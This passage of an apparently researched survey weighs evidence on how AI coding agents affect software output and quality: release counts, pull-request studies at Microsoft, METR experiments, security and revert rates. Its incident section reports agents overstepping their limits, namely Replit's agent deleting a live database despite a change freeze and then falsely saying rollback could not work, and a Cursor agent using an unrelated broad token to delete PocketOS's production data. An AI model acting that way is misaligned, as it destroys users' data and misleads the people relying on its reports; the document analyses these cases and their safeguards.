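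Pull requests are two stages away from a release, so doubling them would raise releases by about 25 percent. In the model, a tool that helps with the later stages can therefore raise releases more than one that writes code much faster. Local agents can also help people prepare commits and pull requests, for example by summarizing the changes. This may be why releases rose by 20 percent with local agents, more than is possible in the model for a tool that only writes code.

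If AI output needed no review, all ten pull requests in the earlier example would count. The 26 percent limit would also disappear at any stage where AI could do all the remaining work, since doubling both the code and the work done on it doubles the output. The limit would then come from the next stage that still needed people. If no stage needed people, the only limit on output in the model would be the cost of running the AI.

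A team can't get this result just by skipping review. In the model, output that needs review but doesn't get it is worthless. On public GitHub, however, developers often merge such code, and its defects may reach users. The researchers interpret the model's final output as the quality of released software, but their data are counts of releases, so the study can't show whether a team that stops reviewing code ends up with more useful software.

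### Other reasons releases might lag

The model's fit is weak evidence that human work causes the gap. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers, σ and θ, to match five results for autocomplete, and they call the model highly stylized. They didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing, but Chen and Stratton estimated reviewing labor at companies, where finished tasks also grew much less than code.

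Some of the pattern appears without AI. After adopting Docker, developers changed 183 percent more lines of code but made only 23 percent more commits and 12 percent more releases. Lines of code can rise without much more useful work being done, and AI-written code is often wordier. The gap between growth in lines and growth in commits is therefore poor evidence of a human bottleneck. The gap between growth in pull requests and growth in releases is better evidence, but it is smaller.

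Review is also only one of the tasks that can hold up a release. An opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, testing, compliance and release processes as the real limits on shipping. Faster code review wouldn't help a team that is waiting for legal approval or hasn't decided what to build. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer looks beyond faster review and suggests smaller teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

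Releases may also lag because users don't want more software. To look for signs of this, the researchers counted new apps and their use in several app stores. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase. New iPhone and iPad apps at least doubled, so a 30 percent increase in releases among developers who already published software probably doesn't count much of the growth from newcomers.

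Yet total use of the new apps didn't increase. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users and don't seem to match people's tastes better. The second conclusion is too strong. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number of apps with that many ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may have found an app that suits them better without using apps more overall. The flat usage totals are still good evidence against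 a large increase in use, but they don't show whether the apps were poor or people just didn't find them.

Delay could also explain part of the gap. The effect of local agents on releases built up gradually, and the study follows developers for only 30 weeks after adoption, so a large feature begun near the end of that period might not reach users until much later. The tools were changing too. Among early Claude Code adopters, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The GitHub data end in March 2026, before the reviewing models became defaults.

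Finally, the study covers only public repositories. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that the study's method identified 24 percent of the cloud agent's users, because the rest worked only in private repositories. The identified users did about 73 percent of their work with the agent in public repositories. The study therefore gives a fairly full picture of these developers but very little information about people who write software only for their employer. A company may also update its website several times a day without ever creating a GitHub release.

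### Merged pull requests inside companies

Studies inside companies avoid some of these problems, but they usually don't follow code past the merge. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool in early 2026. For engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January, they predicted how many pull requests the group would have merged without the tools, based on colleagues who never used them. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24 percent more than predicted (95 percent interval, 14.5 to 33.7 percent).

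The increase was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Cursor in open-source projects, where the gain had disappeared by the third month. Four months is long enough to rule out a novelty effect that fades so quickly, but not a slower decline.

The engineers chose whether to use the tools, and they were much more likely to try Copilot's tool when many others under the same second-level manager already used it. A busy shared project could therefore explain part of the increase. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no increase, so the two groups weren't already diverging that autumn. This check can't rule out the effect of something else that changed in January.

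A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more when they used it on at least five days. But people may use an agent more in weeks when they have more, or easier, code to write. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) examined this problem with 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that the study still found gains after controlling for effort.

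Microsoft's 24 percent is well below the 65 percent increase in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found for local agents, but the two results may be compatible. In the public GitHub data, the increase was only 26 percent for developers in the second most active tenth and 9 percent for those in the most active tenth. Microsoft's sample included only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, so it excluded many of the people whose percentage gains tend to be largest. These engineers could already use Copilot in their editors, so the study measured only the additional effect of command-line agents.

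Some of the additional pull requests at Microsoft contained work that engineers would otherwise have skipped, such as splitting a huge test project into five files. A change like this may make later work easier without giving users anything new, so it could raise the number of merged pull requests long before it affects a release.

Copilot's tool had the larger effect, at 25 percent compared with 11 percent for Claude Code, in weeks when engineers used each at all. People may use the two for different tasks, and Copilot's tool may fit Microsoft's way of working better, so the difference doesn't show that it is the better agent. All three authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

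Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago similarly found that organizations merged 39 percent more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent, according to the aggregator Plushcap's summary of Cursor's own post. Developers accepted the agent's code at a 6 percent higher rate for each additional standard deviation of experience. Experienced developers may be better at judging the code or asking for it. LeadDev reports that developers asked the agent to write code in nearly two-thirds of first messages, while experienced developers were more likely to ask for plans or explanations.

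Neither the Microsoft study nor the reported Cursor result shows how much of the merged code reached users or was worth having. A company could learn more by tracking each change from merge to release, then recording whether customers used it and how often someone had to fix or remove it.

### METR's slowdown

Critics of coding agents often cite an older METR experiment in which developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The experiment randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

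Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the adoption studies, but only for those developers, tasks and tools. The developers mostly used Cursor with models from the first half of 2025, so the result doesn't describe what agents do for developers in late 2026. People who know a project very well may also have the least to gain from an agent, since they can often write a change faster than they can explain it to the agent and check the result.

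In its February follow-up, METR (2026) described difficulties in updating the experiment, including selection bias in the tasks developers chose. If developers leave out the tasks they least want to do by hand, the experiment loses the tasks where AI might save the most time, and its estimate of the time saved comes out too low. METR planned shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules. It also planned to use questionnaires and records of how developers work with AI, which are easier to collect but can't replace random assignment.

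## Errors and damage that approval and review let through

Counts of commits and releases don't measure errors or damage. An agent can do damage during a run, for example by deleting a database, and pull-request review comes too late to prevent it. An agent can also write faulty code that passes review and causes problems weeks later.

### Replit's deletion of a live database

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, which nobody gave.

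The freeze seems to have been an instruction rather than a technical lock, since the commands still ran. The agent was working in the development environment, where people build and test software, but it could also change the production database, which holds the real data.

The agent wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but according to Lemkin's post, reproduced by LatestLY, the rollback worked. The agent also wrote in an apology that it had panicked. It generated this explanation after the event, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause, and the false claim about the rollback is another reason to distrust it.

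Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. Separating the databases is the strongest of these protections because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or on a person reading a prompt.

### PocketOS and the stored token

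A similar deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April, its Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials while working in staging, a test copy of the system. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the production database and, it seemed, its backups were gone.

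Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this and offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes the company hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Each side had reason to blame the other, so the points they agree on, including the command and the token's broad access, are probably reliable.

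Crane doesn't say which approval mode Cursor was in, so it isn't clear whether anyone had a chance to refuse the command. A permission prompt would have shown `volumeDelete` and an ID beginning with `3d2c42fb`, but not whether the volume belonged to staging or production. Someone who refused every deletion they hadn't asked for would have stopped it, but someone who assumed the agent could only affect staging might have approved it.

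Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers were arriving to collect cars. The companies had lost a day's normal work by the time Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had connected with Crane. In a post written before the recovery, Crane complained of more than 30 hours without a clear answer.

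| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Change nothing without approval | Run no destructive Git commands unless asked |
| What the agent could reach | The production database, from development | Everything in the Railway account |
| Who approved the deletion | Nobody | Nobody requested it; unclear whether Cursor showed a prompt |
| Recovery | Rollback worked | Hosting company restored the data two days later |
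| Main technical change afterwards | Separate development and production databases | 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent |

Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect at once. The delay now applies to both, and to backups. It helps no matter who or what approved a deletion, provided someone notices in time.

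### Amazon's disputed approval rule

The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described a company that, after outages, began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code. In March 2026, news outlets reported a similar rule at Amazon, but Amazon says it has no such rule.

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one in which customers couldn't check out for about six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that, under a briefing note by senior vice president Dave Treadwell, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a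 factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false, and *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company specifically denied the sign-off rule. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, requiring approval for the agent's actions wouldn't have prevented the incident, because a person acted on the advice.

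Amazon was investing heavily in AI and had a reason to play down AI's role in the outages. But the leaked documents record managers' suspicions rather than the findings of an investigation, so they don't establish that AI caused them. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a temporary policy of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. If the policy covered all changes to those systems, it would have slowed AI-assisted work without singling it out, which could explain part of the disagreement.

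Amazon does confirm that it added a human check after an earlier failure. In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track cloud spending went down in one region, and the Financial Times blamed AI. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and says its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. Both explanations could be true, as they were at PocketOS, where the agent issued the deletion and an overly broad token let it succeed. Amazon's peer review rule is closer to action approval than to code review, because it controls who can reach the live system.

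### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much human reviewers add to automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects that grades AI fixes with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told where each patch came from.

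METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores still averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

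Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but were too wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. A team that merged whenever the tests passed would have accepted all of them. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but only on 8-minute tasks if it means satisfying the maintainers. The exact times are uncertain because most tasks in the set are similar in length.

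Merge decisions also depend on the reviewer. Nearly a third of the human patches that these projects had once accepted failed a second review, though standards may have changed since then and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks.

Agents had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which made the test harder than real work, but METR also told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made it easier. The test doesn't cover the agents of late 2026. METR found only weak evidence that the scores maintainers gave were improving more slowly than the automated ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release.

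### Security changes and security flaws

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how projects treat agents' security work. The researchers searched AIDev's curated pull requests for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", read the 2,598 matches and confirmed 1,293 as security-related. Of those that had closed, 61.5 percent had merged, compared with 77.3 percent of agents' other pull requests. The security changes stayed open for a median of almost four hours, compared with about seven minutes for the others, and received 2.5 times as many comments.

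Most of the difference in merge rates between security changes and others comes from size. Siddiq and colleagues measured size by description length and found no clear gap among pull requests with short or medium descriptions. Among those with long descriptions, 53.4 percent of security changes merged, compared with 60.2 percent of others. If security changes in each size group had merged as often as the others, about 66 percent would have merged overall, so size accounts for roughly 11 of the 16 percentage points. Description length is a crude measure of size, though, because Codex writes much shorter descriptions than Copilot or Claude Code.

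In the same repositories, people's security-related pull requests merged 79.2 percent of the time, almost 18 points more often than agents' did. The comparison isn't adjusted for size, and Copilot opens a draft before doing the work, which also lowers the agents' rate.

These acceptance figures don't show how many vulnerabilities got past reviewers, because reviewers may reject safe changes and merge flawed ones. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the code itself for risky patterns, such as passwords written directly into a program, and found at least one in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Claude Code's share was 9.5 percent, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more code in which a pattern could appear.

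The search can't confirm that an attacker could exploit a line. It also misses flaws in how parts of a program work together. For example, if the online shop let one customer open another's invoice by changing a number in the web address, the code might contain none of the patterns the search looks for.

### Fixes and reverts after the merge

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents using SonarQube, a program that checks code for known kinds of problems. Most of the problems these fixes introduced made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The study compares five agents only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people's fixes introduce fewer problems.

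In *Who Finishes the Job?*, which includes a human comparison, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for bug fixes made within 30 days of a merge that changed at least one of the same files. Human annotators and an AI model then judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change. Of agents' merged pull requests, 22.9 percent had such a fix, but only 4.5 percent had one that corrected the earlier change, so counting every later fix would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

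In the period with data on both groups, 3.7 percent of agents' merges needed such a correction, compared with 2.3 percent of people's, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a correction were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent interval, 1.10 to 2.39).

The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Working habits may also affect the results. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, and the same agent opened 69.6 percent of the corrections to agents' work. Some developers may merge an agent's change within minutes, notice a problem when they use it and ask the agent to fix it. A developer who spent longer on review would have found the same problem before the merge, and this study wouldn't have counted it.

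Kraishan counted reverts, which undo a change, over 90 days. The two measures rank the agents differently:

| | Corrected within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | 2.3%, over a shorter study period | 11.5% |

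Codex has the highest rate of corrections and the lowest rate of reverts. Its users may prefer to repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, but the way Kraishan counted reverts could also explain the difference. Kraishan searched the history of each pull request's most-changed file for commit messages that mention a revert, so a later revert of somebody else's work on that file could count as a revert of the original pull request. The revert rate for pull requests written by people is about five times their rate of confirmed corrections, which suggests that this miscounting happens often.

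Codex's low revert rate may also reflect one unusual project. Siddiq and colleagues found that a single repository supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 agent pull requests, more than the total opened by any agent except Codex. Kraishan capped the number of human pull requests from each repository but included nearly all of Codex's merged pull requests.

Both studies use pull requests from July 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether newer agents need fewer corrections or whether developers now review the agents' work less carefully.

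### Why incident and bug counts disagree

Evidence from inside companies conflicts more sharply. Faros reports far more incidents per pull request on teams that use AI heavily, but Chen and Stratton find no significant rise in bug reports per developer.

The findings would still conflict if both used the same denominator, whether pull requests or developers. Developers in Faros's data merged more pull requests, so incidents per developer must have risen even faster than incidents per pull request. At Chen and Stratton's firms, the number of pull requests rose by 35.7 percent. If each developer opened that many more and bug reports per developer stayed the same, bug reports per pull request fell by about 26 percent.

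However, the two sources count different events. An incident is usually a failure in a running service, while a bug report can describe anything from lost orders to a misplaced button. A few bad changes could cause several outages without noticeably raising the number of bug reports. Chen and Stratton's study, unlike Faros's, has a comparison group, but its result doesn't rule out a modest increase in bugs or an increase in severe ones.

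Even an accurate count of incidents can mislead without the number of changes behind it. In this illustration, a company starts using agents and doubles its output:

| | Changes merged | Incidents | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, people only | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| After, people | 150 | 3 | 2 |
| After, agents | 250 | 5 | 2 |

A company's incidents could double to eight, with agents' changes causing five of them, even if those changes were no riskier than people's. This would happen if agents made five-eighths of the changes. If the same number of agent changes had caused ten incidents, each would have been twice as risky on average as a person's change, but that wouldn't prove that agents write worse code, because the company might have given them harder tasks. If it gave them only easy tasks, agents could write worse code and still cause incidents at the same rate as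 people.

Public incidents are even harder to interpret. Those at Replit and PocketOS show that agents can delete production databases, but nobody has counted how many agents had similar access and did no damage, or how often people make the same mistake. Zhong and colleagues' reports of misused files and Anthropic's harm rates for auto mode have the same limitation.

The failure rate per change is the right measure for comparing agents with people, but customers notice the total number of incidents, which rises from four to eight in the illustration. To avoid any increase, the company would have to halve its failure rate as it doubled the number of changes.
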